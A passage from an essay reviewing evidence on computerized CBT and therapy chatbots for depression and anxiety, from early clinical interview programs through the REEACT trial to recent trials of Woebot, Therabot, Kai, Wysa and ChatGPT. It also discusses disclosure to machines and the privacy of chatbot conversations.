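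Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared computers with different things. The two later meta-analyses compared them with paper questionnaires, which people also fill in without an interviewer. The gap can be much larger when the comparison is with a face-to-face interview. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites work by Sudman and Bradburn that found a large difference between face-to-face interviews and surveys that people answered by telephone or on their own. We should expect this pattern if fear of judgment is the cause, because switching from paper to a screen doesn't remove an interviewer.

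*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* reports an experiment in which a person or an automated system interviewed more than 600 people, by voice or by text. People admitted to more embarrassing behavior when the interviewer was automated, and also when the interview was by text. The published statistics imply that each difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effects also varied by question. People reported more frequent drinking to the automated interviewer, while text made the reliable difference for the number of sex partners. Texting with a human stranger, who can't be seen or heard, provides some of the protection that people get from a machine.

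Privacy does not fully prevent dishonest answers. According to the review of sexual behavior surveys, anonymity alone has only a minimal effect in carefully controlled studies, and some people misreport wildly even on anonymous paper forms. One reason may be that people also deceive themselves. According to the work on data collection, how public the answers are affects people's deliberate attempts to look good but not their self-deception. A man who has persuaded himself that he drinks moderately, for example, will tell a chatbot the same thing he tells his doctor.

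### Confiding without believing

If people confide in a program because nobody is judging them, they don't have to think it is any good. Slack's early interviews offered no treatment, and patients could confide by pressing a key marked "Yes". In the 1970s, he and his brother Charles used a program that encouraged people to talk aloud about their problems into a tape recorder. He described the computer as "noncomprehending as a listener". In a later controlled study, talking aloud to it lowered people's anxiety and heart rate more than thinking quietly did, so they could benefit from talking without receiving any advice.

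One user of Colby's program confided in it while openly despising it. In a conversation that Spitzer and Endicott reprint, the user called the program a stupid machine, objected that it had no feelings and could not experience what a person does, and complained that the two of them were not communicating, but kept typing. Weizenbaum's secretary may also have had a low opinion of ELIZA.

Users of language models describe a similar mixture. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used systems such as ChatGPT for support. Eleven valued having somewhere to talk without being judged. One man had deliberately withheld information from his therapist but felt able to share it with ChatGPT. Another found sexual anxiety too embarrassing to raise with a counselor and discussed it with Microsoft's Copilot instead.

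They also had reasons besides worry about being judged. The man who had held back from his therapist was also supporting his father through cancer, and he talked to ChatGPT every day to avoid adding to his father's burden. Others liked typing at their own pace.

The same interviewees considered language models inadequate for crises, trauma and complicated social situations. They based this judgment partly on their own experience of therapy, which many other users lack. People can still both confide in a chatbot and believe what it tells them. The man who asked Copilot about sexual anxiety, for example, expected honest answers from it.

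### Who can read the conversation?

A person who expects little from a program's advice may still trust it to keep a secret, and that trust can easily be mistaken. In the virtual interviewer experiment, some participants who thought they were alone with a computer were talking to the hidden operator, and they were no more guarded than those whose interviewer was automated. Gratch and colleagues quote Weisband and Kiesler's phrase "illusion of privacy" for the feeling that answers disappear into the machine.

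In the early clinical programs, the answers usually went to a doctor treating the patient. Greist and colleagues describe interviews that let patients decide afterwards how the clinic could use their answers, or delete them. Slack thought nobody should see a patient's answers without the patient's permission. Psychiatrists still worried about privacy. According to Spitzer and Endicott, they feared large-scale access by cooperating government agencies more than the occasional snooper, and only legislation could resolve that concern. Paper files were not secure either, since a visitor could sometimes get a patient's chart just by asking for it.

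People who confide in a general-purpose assistant are sharing what they type with a company, and the law protects them less than it protects a psychotherapist's patients. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot compel disclosure of confidential conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged in a July 2025 interview that conversations with ChatGPT had no equivalent privilege and that a court could require the company to produce them. Two months earlier, a judge in a copyright case had ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until September 2025. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose the ads and posts they see.

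Purohit and Heuer found that their interviewees often took responsibility for protecting their own privacy, and they ask whether companies and regulators should do that instead. They interviewed twenty volunteers from a research panel, so the study can't show how many users take such care or know what the law protects. Even a careful user who deletes a conversation about an affair might not foresee that a lawsuit between two companies could keep it on file. That is some reason for a model to be plain about confidentiality, because the chat window looks just as private whether or not the conversation is kept.

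## Did computerized CBT work, and why did so few people finish it?

The interview programs that Slack and Greist wrote in Wisconsin asked patients about their troubles but offered no treatment. In the early 1980s Paulette Selmi, a doctoral student working with Greist, turned the same kind of interview into a course of cognitive behavioral therapy. Courses like hers did well in early trials, and in 2006 official advisers told Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that it could offer two of them. Independent researchers later tested one of these and a free alternative on family doctors' patients. Most people gave up after a session or two, and four months later they were no less depressed than patients who received only usual care.

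### From conversation to lessons

Selmi abandoned free conversation because Colby's 1966 program had annoyed its users and her own system could do little with long typed answers. CBT suited a computer better because the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues had published a manual describing the usual course of treatment. Selmi's program, MORTON, took six to eight sessions over six weeks, while a therapist typically needed 20 sessions over 12 weeks.

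There was also an economic argument. Selmi and colleagues called mental health care "pretechnological", meaning that one highly trained person did all the work, from the first interview to the last session, at a high cost per patient. If a program did the routine teaching, technicians could supervise most patients, and therapists would have more time for difficult cases.

In the first session, MORTON gave its name, addressed the patient by first name and used "I". It asked about the patient's expectations of therapy and main complaints, and used the answers to choose the homework. The patient then filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire that the program repeated every week. After that, the program gave a lesson on the theory that thoughts cause moods, with multiple-choice questions to check that the patient had understood it. The session took 40 to 50 minutes.

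The second session began with an agenda, a new depression score and a review of the homework. In a published excerpt, the program asks a patient called John to imagine an employee whose boss is yelling at him and who thinks he can't do anything right. John chooses "depressed" as the likely feeling, and the program replies "Good work!" In the next example, the employee thinks the boss has a nerve. John chooses "depressed" again, and the program tells him that the employee would be angry and that different thoughts about the same situation can produce different feelings.

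MORTON could catch John's mistake because Selmi's team had written both the questions and the correct answers, whereas DOCTOR had no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. But this also meant that MORTON mostly discussed invented people. John had to apply the lesson to his own life, largely through written homework such as noting which situations made him depressed. Later sessions taught patients to spot distorted thoughts and work out more rational responses, and the last one covered how to deal with future depressions.

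### MORTON against a therapist

In *Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1990), Selmi and her colleagues randomly assigned 36 volunteers with major or minor depression to six sessions with a computer, six sessions with a therapist, or a waiting list. Both treated groups improved significantly more than the waitlist group, and the difference remained two months later. The computer and therapist groups did not differ from each other at either point. On the Beck Depression Inventory, the effect size at follow-up was 1.47 for the computer and 1.2 for the therapist, both very large.

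Nobody dropped out. Patients who saw the therapist rated themselves better understood, but the computer group improved about as much, so feeling less understood did not noticeably limit their improvement.

This result was promising, but it doesn't show that the program was as good as a therapist. With about a dozen people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation between the two treatments. Both probably looked better against a waitlist than they would have against usual care. The people who ran the trial had also built the program. Greist himself told Psychiatric Times in 1997 that such programs were "not intended to substitute for or replace a clinician".

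Colby kept working on programs that could converse. Around 1990, he and his son Peter released *Overcoming Depression*, which combined written lessons and a simulated dialogue with a therapist. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* (1999), Colby described himself as a psychiatrist who wanted to use computers for talk therapy, and quoted Socrates on curing the soul with "fair words".

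In 1993 Bowers, Stuart and MacFarlane tested the program on 22 people in hospital with major depression. All of them took antidepressants and received the ward's usual care. Six also used the program, and eight had CBT with a therapist. Those who saw a therapist improved more than those who used the program, who did no better than the patients who had neither. Three people dropped out after learning that they would get the computer.

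These results are not enough to conclude that lessons work and conversation does not, because Bowers's patients were much more ill than Selmi's volunteers and there were very few of them. The computer group also missed part of the treatment, since its only homework was to review a printout of the dialogue, while the therapist's patients had to practice new behavior between sessions.

### How the programs entered the health service

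By the early 2000s, British family doctors (GPs) reported waits of up to 18 months for some psychological therapies. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, declined to recommend computerized CBT in 2002. It changed its mind four years later. NICE's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and anxiety* (2006) reviewed five programs and recommended two:

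- Beating the Blues, for mild and moderate depression. It consists of a 15-minute video and eight weekly sessions of about an hour, with homework in between. Patients normally used it at their GP's practice, and the GP or another professional received a progress report after each session, including any suicidal thoughts.
- FearFighter, for panic and phobias. It has nine steps and teaches people to expose themselves gradually to what they fear. A therapist spoke to the patient for five minutes before each session and up to 15 minutes afterwards.

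The evidence for Beating the Blues came mainly from a trial of 274 patients by a team that included the program's developers. Compared with whatever treatment the GP prescribed, the program had an impressive effect size of 0.65 on depression. However, the researchers assessed only about two-thirds of the patients at six months.

FearFighter had weaker support. In one trial, patients who used it and patients who saw a therapist both improved, while a relaxation group did not. FearFighter took about 76 minutes of a therapist's time per patient, compared with 283 for therapist-led treatment, but almost twice as many people dropped out. NICE's committee thought a therapist would be more cost-effective, but it also took into account the shortage of trained therapists.

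NICE rejected the other three programs, though it allowed two of them to be used in research. One was *Overcoming Depression: a Five Areas Approach*, a British CD-ROM unrelated to Colby's program. The committee refused to assume that evidence for one program applied to another, because the programs differed in presentation, style and complexity. In its 2009 depression guidelines, however, NICE endorsed computerized CBT in general, provided a program met certain quality criteria. This allowed for MoodGYM, a free website from the Australian National University with five weekly modules and a sixth week of revision.

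### The REEACT trial

NICE's advisers had asked for an independent evaluation, and the British government's health research institute paid for one. Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) reported the results in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*. The REEACT trial recruited 691 adults from 83 GP practices in England. All scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and the average was nearly 17, which counts as moderately severe depression. About seven in ten had been depressed before.

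The researchers randomly assigned 210 people to Beating the Blues, 242 to MoodGYM and 239 to usual GP care alone. Everyone could have antidepressants, counseling or any other treatment their GP would normally arrange. People in the two computer groups mostly used the programs at home, and trained technicians phoned them every week to encourage them and solve technical problems. The technicians did not explain CBT in detail or go through the homework.

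This table gives the share of people who still scored 10 or more, among those the researchers could reach:

| Group | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the Blues and usual care | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| MoodGYM and usual care | 49% | 30% | 34% |
| Usual care alone | 44% | 40% | 39% |

Neither program had any advantage over usual care at four months, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test. MoodGYM did better than usual care at 12 months, but by 24 months that difference was no longer statistically reliable. A benefit that is absent just after people use a program but appears eight months later is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

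Few people used the programs much. About 80% logged in at least once, but the median was two of eight sessions for Beating the Blues and one of six for MoodGYM. Only 60 of the 452 people offered a program (13%) finished it. Technicians made six or seven support calls per person, but people answered only about three, and the phone support they received averaged about six minutes.

Gilbody and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 15 percentage points in recovery, and they acknowledge that it could have missed a smaller one. About a quarter of the participants were lost to follow-up by four months, and 19% of the usual-care group said they had used some form of computerized CBT, which could also have hidden a benefit. But their analysis of average PHQ-9 scores is more precise. At four months, the most favorable effect compatible with the data was 0.12 for Beating the Blues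 and 0.19 for MoodGYM, so an effect of 0.65, as in the developers' trial, is very unlikely in these conditions.

### Why the earlier trial went better

Developers may design and report trials in ways that favor their own product, often without meaning to. They also tend to be enthusiastic, and patients may pick this up. REEACT's researchers had no stake in either program. But the researchers' independence doesn't by itself explain why patients logged off, so we also need to consider what was different for the patients.

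Gilbody and colleagues point out that many earlier trials recruited people through the internet or at specialist clinics, while theirs took place entirely in general practice. People who answer an advertisement for an online program have already decided they want one. This may explain the good results of some other programs, but it is a weaker explanation for those of Beating the Blues, because the developers' trial also recruited patients through GPs.

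The severity of patients' depression is another possible explanation. An editorial on the trial argued that its patients were more ill than those who usually get this kind of help, and that computerized CBT would probably remain useful (Price, 2015, *Computer CBT programmes for depression 'of no benefit'*). The experts who advised NICE had also said that it was unsuitable for severe depression. But in REEACT, people with milder depression did not use the programs much either.

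The amount of human contact is the most convincing explanation. In an early trial of Beating the Blues, a nurse spent five minutes with the patient at the beginning and end of each session, no more than 90 minutes in total. The nurse did not give therapy, but the patient had an appointment at the practice, and somebody would notice if they missed it. REEACT patients logged in from home and had a weekly call that was easy to ignore.

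Patients' accounts fit this explanation. They said it was hard to keep logging on while depressed and that they wanted more support from a clinician. Many stopped when they did not get it. NIHR's *Online cognitive behavioural therapy is no more effective than usual GP care*, a summary by the institute that funded the trial, concluded that computerized CBT would probably need more intensive support from a trained professional to have a role in treating depression.

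### What guided and unguided programs achieve

Comparing two trials can only suggest that support matters, because the trials also differed in other ways. Combining many trials gives better evidence, and trials that give everyone the same program and vary only the support give better evidence still.

Karyotaki and colleagues obtained each participant's original data from the trial teams and analyzed it, which is more informative than pooling published averages. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* summarizes two of their analyses. In 13 trials with 3,876 participants, self-guided internet CBT had an effect size of 0.27 on depression compared with control groups. In 24 trials with 4,889 participants, people who used guided programs had about 2.5 times the odds of a clear improvement compared with control groups. If 20% of a control group improved that much,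 about 38% of the guided group would be expected to do so. An odds ratio of 2.5 converts, by a common rule, to an effect size of about 0.5, nearly twice the self-guided figure.

In the same work, people in the guided trials who started out more depressed were somewhat more likely to recover fully after treatment. This weakens the argument from severity, because severe symptoms do not seem to stop people from benefiting when somebody is helping them.

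Other reviews also found that unguided programs help a little. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* found an effect of 0.31 on depression across 34 trials, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers excluded trials with a high risk of bias and adjusted for unpublished results. An effect that small can still be worthwhile for a website that costs almost nothing per user. Wright, Owen and Richards (2019), in *Computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy for depression*, found much larger effects when a clinician or another helper gave modest support.

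Completion rates differ even more than symptoms do. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a review by Richards and Richardson in which 72% of people completed programs with a therapist's support, 65% with administrative support only, and 26% with no support. The administrative staff helped people through the program without giving therapy, so much of the improvement in completion seems to come from having a person involved at all. In REEACT, however, technicians offered similar help and most people still left. The people in the reviewed trials may have been more motivated, or the staff may have been better at reaching them.

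A small trial of BTSteps, one of the programs NICE turned down, tested support more directly. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder used the program through automated phone calls and a workbook. All 44 had access to human support, but half received it at scheduled times and the other half had to ask for it. According to NICE, the scheduled group improved more, by 0.77 on the main symptom scale after 17 weeks. NICE found problems with the trial's methods, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if the result is right, telling people that help is available isn't enough, because those who need it may not ask.

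Therapists can also use a program to do part of their work. Psychiatric News' *Computer-Assisted CBT for Depression Found Equivalent to Standard CBT* (2017) reports a 16-week trial with 154 patients that compared standard CBT with a program combined with visits to a therapist. Recovery rates were about the same in both groups, and the researchers planned for the computer group to need only about a third of the usual therapist time. This is close to what Selmi had hoped for in 1982, except that the therapist stays involved with every patient.

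### Does the advantage of guidance last?

The benefit of guidance seems to be largest at the end of treatment. *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People* (2025) cites another analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, of 39 trials, in which guided programs outperformed unguided ones after treatment but not six or 12 months later. According to *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, Gilbody's team later compared guided with unguided use and found the same pattern. The guided group was less depressed at four months but not at 12.

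This suggests that guidance speeds up people's recovery more than it changes their long-term outcome. Guidance is still worthwhile, because several months of milder depression matter a great deal to the person who has it, and some people might otherwise lose a job or a relationship in that time.

Recent trials and reviews mostly support this view, though many of them concern conditions other than depression:

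- *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) combined 12 direct comparisons between guided and unguided self-help. Guidance had a small advantage of 0.26, and the results were consistent from trial to trial.
- *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (2025) found large effects on anxiety for both versions compared with a waitlist. The guided version also improved sleep and depression, while the unguided one did not reliably do so.
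- In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Group-Blended and Individual-Unguided Online Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy* (2025), people with cancer completed fewer sessions when they worked alone. Only the guided group was less distressed straight after treatment, but both groups had benefited by the later follow-up.

*Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025) reports a higher average effect of 0.62 for depression. That figure covers digital treatments as a group, so it would be wrong to expect as much from a program that people use alone.

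Guided programs can also do well outside trials. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* pooled 19 studies of guided programs in ordinary services and found a before-and-after improvement of 1.78 for depression. None of the studies had a randomized control group, so some of that improvement might have happened without the programs. The review is better evidence that services can run guided programs and that patients find them acceptable.

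### Is unfinished therapy a failure of trust?

REEACT is an example of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. The programs taught standard CBT, which helps many people with depression, but most patients who started them did not finish. Gilbody and colleagues blame their result on low engagement rather than the treatment.

They are probably right, but the trial can't prove it, because we don't know how the people who stopped would have done if they had carried on. Comparing them with those who finished wouldn't settle it, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to finish. Higher completion doesn't guarantee better results either. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a trial by Christensen and colleagues on generalized anxiety in which phone or email guidance raised completion rates, but no group's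 anxiety improved more than the others'. A supporter may also help in other ways, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or noticing that someone is getting worse.

It is even less certain that patients stopped because they distrusted the programs. Some people clearly object to a computer, such as the three who left Bowers's trial. But Lee and See noted that people may not use even a machine they trust if it takes too much effort. Depression makes almost everything take more effort, so a woman who believes that MoodGYM would help her may still not open it on a bad evening. Telling her about the evidence for CBT would do little to change that, but a call from someone she expects to hear from might get her started.

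People may also trust a person more than a program without benefiting more from the person. In 1988 Ghosh, Marks and Carr compared a psychiatrist, a computer and a book as guides for people with phobias going through gradual exposure. Patients considered the psychiatrist the most understanding and reliable, but all three groups improved about equally. The computer group also took up 4.7 hours of a therapist's time per patient, slightly more than the psychiatrist group. So the study provides little evidence of what people would do with a computer if nobody were holding them accountable.

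Researchers are now trying to provide some of this contact with software. *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* (2025) describes a 106-person trial that added a virtual coach or personalized phone messages to an unguided program, and *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (2026) considers robots for the same purpose. Software should be able to help if people mainly need a reminder at the right moment, but it will help less if they keep going because they don't want to let another person down.

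## Do therapy chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

Therapy chatbots deliver the lessons of computerized CBT through conversation, partly to keep people from quitting. In most trials they relieve depression a little over a few weeks, about as much as self-guided courses did. Results for anxiety are less consistent. The benefit is usually largest when chatbots are compared with a waiting list, and it tends to shrink when the comparison group gets real help.

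### Woebot and the e-book

In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) reported what they believed was the first randomized trial of a text-based therapy chatbot. They recruited 70 young adults through a US university's social media pages. They gave 34 of them access to the chatbot, Woebot, for two weeks and sent the other 36 a link to a free government e-book about depression in college students.

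Woebot followed a decision tree written by its designers. Each chat began with questions about what the student was doing and how they felt, then taught an idea from CBT through a short video or a word game. The program messaged students every day or two to start a new chat and followed up on goals they had set. In the first chat, students read that Woebot was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and that a psychologist was monitoring the service, though not in real time.

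After two weeks, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. The groups did not differ on anxiety. Students checked in with Woebot 12 times on average, nearly once a day. This was encouraging after REEACT, where most patients left after a session or two, but two weeks is a short time to hold someone's interest.

The trial had several weaknesses. By the end, 31% of the e-book group had dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing scores. The e-book taught no CBT and gave students no reason to come back to it, so Woebot's advantage could have come from the CBT, the conversation or the regular reminders. The company that made Woebot also took part in the research.

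The anxiety scores are also odd. Both groups initially averaged at least 18 out of 21 on the GAD-7, which would mean that most of a sample recruited through social media had severe anxiety. We should be cautious about concluding from these scores that Woebot has no effect on anxiety.

*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of chatbots for young people, reports that in a later trial, four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as a clinician-led CBT group did. The review found no effect size or significance test for this result, so it is hard to know how close the two were.

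### Therabot

Participants in the 2017 Woebot trial most often complained that it misunderstood them or couldn't handle unexpected answers. Dartmouth College's Therabot instead runs on a language model, which its developers trained on example CBT-based dialogues between therapists and patients.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The trial recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest joined a waitlist. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the app, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts.

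Therabot users improved more than the waitlist group on all three conditions at four and eight weeks. Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in the first four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waitlist. The effect size was about 0.85, close to the 0.95 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for human-supported therapy against a waitlist. People used Therabot for just over six hours on average.

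Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) emphasized that participants trusted the program about as much as they would a professional. Their average score on the Working Alliance Inventory was 3.59 out of 5, similar to scores from outpatient psychotherapy. But nobody in the trial saw a therapist, so this comparison relies on patients in other studies, whose circumstances were different.

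Heinz and colleagues compared Therabot only with a waitlist, so their trial also can't show whether it works as well as therapy. They called for a trial with an active control and a comparison with an equal amount of in-person therapy.

Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot, such as medical advice. The trial therefore did not test how the same software would perform without staff supervision.

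### Kai against group therapy

Researchers in Israel compared a chatbot called Kai with human therapists, which the Therabot trial did not do. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 995 university students who had said they were in distress. The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks with Kai, 12 weeks of group therapy, or a waitlist.

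Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with set exercises from CBT and related therapies. It also sends messages in the morning and evening to help people plan their day and reflect on it. Software scans what users type for signs of danger, and licensed clinicians review anything it flags. The therapy groups met once a week for 90 minutes, each with about 20 students and a psychologist.

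After 12 weeks, Kai users' anxiety scores on the GAD-7 had improved by about 2.2 points more than those of students in either other group. Their depression scores on the PHQ-9 had improved by 2 points more than the waitlist group's. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Most of the benefits lasted for at least three more months, although Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that about 35% of each group had dropped out by then.

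More than half of Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety came from students in the other groups getting worse, which makes the chatbot's result against psychologists less striking. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives average scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai users and rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in the other two groups.

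This is unusual, since people on waitlists normally improve a little. The likely reason is the security situation in Israel. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* mentions that the study took place during prolonged security tensions, and in June 2025 Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war. Kai may have protected students from some of that stress, perhaps because they could use it on a bad night, while the groups met only once a week. That would be a real benefit, but Kai might not have the same advantage in calmer times.

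Group therapy was also a weak comparison for anxiety. Students went to about 10 of the 12 sessions, yet their anxiety rose as much as it did for those on the waitlist. With 20 people in a 90-minute session, each has less than five minutes to speak. The groups did relieve depression compared with the waitlist, and Kai had no clear advantage over them there.

Extra time alone doesn't seem to explain why Kai did better. Students averaged 82 minutes a week on it, which would come to about 16 hours over the whole course. Students in group therapy attended for about 15 hours.

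Reichman University highlighted in its press release that about 58% of students who started with clinical levels of anxiety moved into the healthy range. The second paper reports a similar figure, 52 out of 92, compared with 8 out of 110 on the waitlist. But a student whose GAD-7 score drops from 10 to 9 counts as having moved into the healthy range. Most students started below the threshold, and the researchers had excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

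The researchers also asked whether students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai improved more. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students rated Kai on 15 statements about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from a scale for human counselors. Students who gave higher ratings used Kai more (standardized coefficient 0.31, where 0 would mean no link), and those who used it more improved more (0.58). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the link from alliance to improvement through greater use, which is fairly weak at 0.18.

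The link between students' improvement and their ratings and use of Kai may not be causal, since students who already felt better may have rated it more kindly and used it more. Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and their anxiety improved more. This is consistent with heavy use being helpful, but lonely students may also have had more room to improve.

The results also call for caution because the researchers collaborated with Kai's developer and registered the study in May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data. Registering a trial before it begins lets outsiders check that researchers haven't changed their main measures after seeing results, and this trial's late registration makes that check less reliable.

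### Two trials that found no benefit

Also in 2026, a year-long trial of a generative chatbot for mothers appeared in *JAMA Network Open*, which had also published the Kai trial. According to *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026), the 400 participants came from 49 US states and the District of Columbia. All belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, and all were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received access to the chatbot, and half received a children's book every month.

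The books did just as well as the chatbot. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.1 points on the GAD-7 and 0.2 points on the PHQ-9. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) adds that moderate to severe symptoms were equally common in both groups. The chatbot also made no difference to emergency visits, postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception or sleep.

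This trial was large enough that its data were compatible with a benefit for depression of at most about 1 point on the PHQ-9, half of Kai's advantage over a waitlist. It also lasted far longer than most chatbot trials, and the comparison group got something pleasant that wouldn't be expected to treat depression.

However, the chatbot was probably not designed as therapy. The trial closely matches a University of Maryland trial listed in FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*. Both had the same number of participants and gave the comparison group children's books. The Maryland trial tested Rosie, an educational tool that answers health questions. Participants did not need to be depressed or anxious to join, so many may have had little room to improve. The result is good evidence against expecting a general health chatbot to improve mothers' mental health as a side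 effect, but weaker evidence about programs such as Therabot.

Within the chatbot group, heavier users slept longer but were also more anxious. Yesil points out that anxious people may have turned to the chatbot more often, or the chatbot may have made them worry more. We can't tell which from this trial. The same caution applies to the Kai trial, where heavier use was associated with improvement.

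The other trial that found no benefit tested Wysa, a chatbot that chooses from replies clinicians have approved. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered it to patients in London waiting for psychological treatment from the NHS. The team planned to recruit 480 people, but only 76 entered the trial and 46 completed it. Approval delays shortened the recruitment period, and many patients became ineligible because the service saw them quickly.

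Depression scores fell by 2.6 points in both groups. Patients in both groups also had nearly six NHS therapy sessions on average during the trial, which may explain much of the improvement.

The trial was too small to provide much evidence about whether Wysa works. After adjustment for starting scores, the results were compatible with Wysa users ending up anywhere from almost 3 points better off to more than 3 points worse off. Twelve of the 30 patients who were given Wysa and completed the trial never used it. The researchers managed to interview only four people, but all four said its conversation was limited and repetitive. One complained that the app was "very easy to ignore".

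### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Many people already talk to a general-purpose assistant about their troubles, so a therapy chatbot should ideally do better than one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 147 adults over three weeks.

One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy. In this approach, the client describes what they want to change and looks for a small step toward it, rather than analyzing the problem at length. A second group used ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot, talking to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. The third group only filled in the questionnaires.

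Both chatbot groups improved more on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, than the third group, by 2.7 points with ChatMind and 2.5 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot reliably improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression scale that also covers how much depression interferes with daily life. Kuta and colleagues note that these PHQ-9 gains fell short of the 3.3 points often taken as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

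ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.2 points, which provides no support for the idea that the therapeutic design adds much. The two could still differ in effectiveness, because a trial of this size could have missed a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. Of the people using ChatGPT, 62% completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% for ChatMind. ChatMind took more effort to set up, and some people may have found its structured sessions tiresome.

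The results are less certain than they look. The planned comparison of ChatMind with the control group only just remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They had not planned to compare ChatGPT with the control group, and they did not apply this correction to that comparison. Many people also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% did not complete the final survey, while one of its tables gives a dropout rate of 52%.

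Participants began with a favorable view of AI therapy and knew which group they were in. Those who got a chatbot may have reported feeling better simply because they liked the idea of AI therapy, and those who got only questionnaires may have been disappointed. ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well, as we would expect if most of the benefit came from participants' belief that the AI would help.

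### What the control group changes

The table below shows how many more points each program's users improved on the PHQ-9 than the comparison group. For Woebot, it shows how much lower users scored than the comparison group at the end.

| Program | Comparison group | Length | Advantage on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (people with depression) | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
| Kai | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 |
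| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Woebot | E-book | 2 weeks | 2.5 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7 (uncertain) |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 (uncertain) |
| Chatbot for mothers | Children's books | 12 months | 0.2 (uncertain) |
| Wysa | Usual NHS care | 12 weeks | -0.3 (uncertain) |

All four comparisons with people who were given nothing favored the chatbot by at least 2 points. In the five comparisons where the control group was given an alternative to the chatbot, only Woebot showed a reliable advantage. Its control group was given an e-book, and about half of the students who stayed in that group left comments suggesting they had read it.

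The trials also differ in other ways. Therabot's participants with depression had more severe symptoms than the students in the Kai trial, so they had more room to improve. The trial with the longest follow-up found no benefit, and we can't tell how much its length, comparison group or chatbot contributed to that result. But the Kai trial compared the same group of Kai users with both a waitlist and group therapy, and Kai's advantage on depression was about three times as large against the waitlist as against group therapy.

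The control group determines what a chatbot trial can show. Comparison with a waitlist shows whether a health service should offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing for several weeks. Colby made this case for computer therapy in 1966, and the recent trials give it some support. Comparison with group therapy tests whether a chatbot could replace a therapist, and comparison with ChatGPT tests whether a specialized product is worth building or paying for. A trial that answers one of these questions well may show almost nothing about the others.

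### Why the pooled results differ

Meta-analyses of chatbot trials have produced quite different averages for what sounds like the same question:

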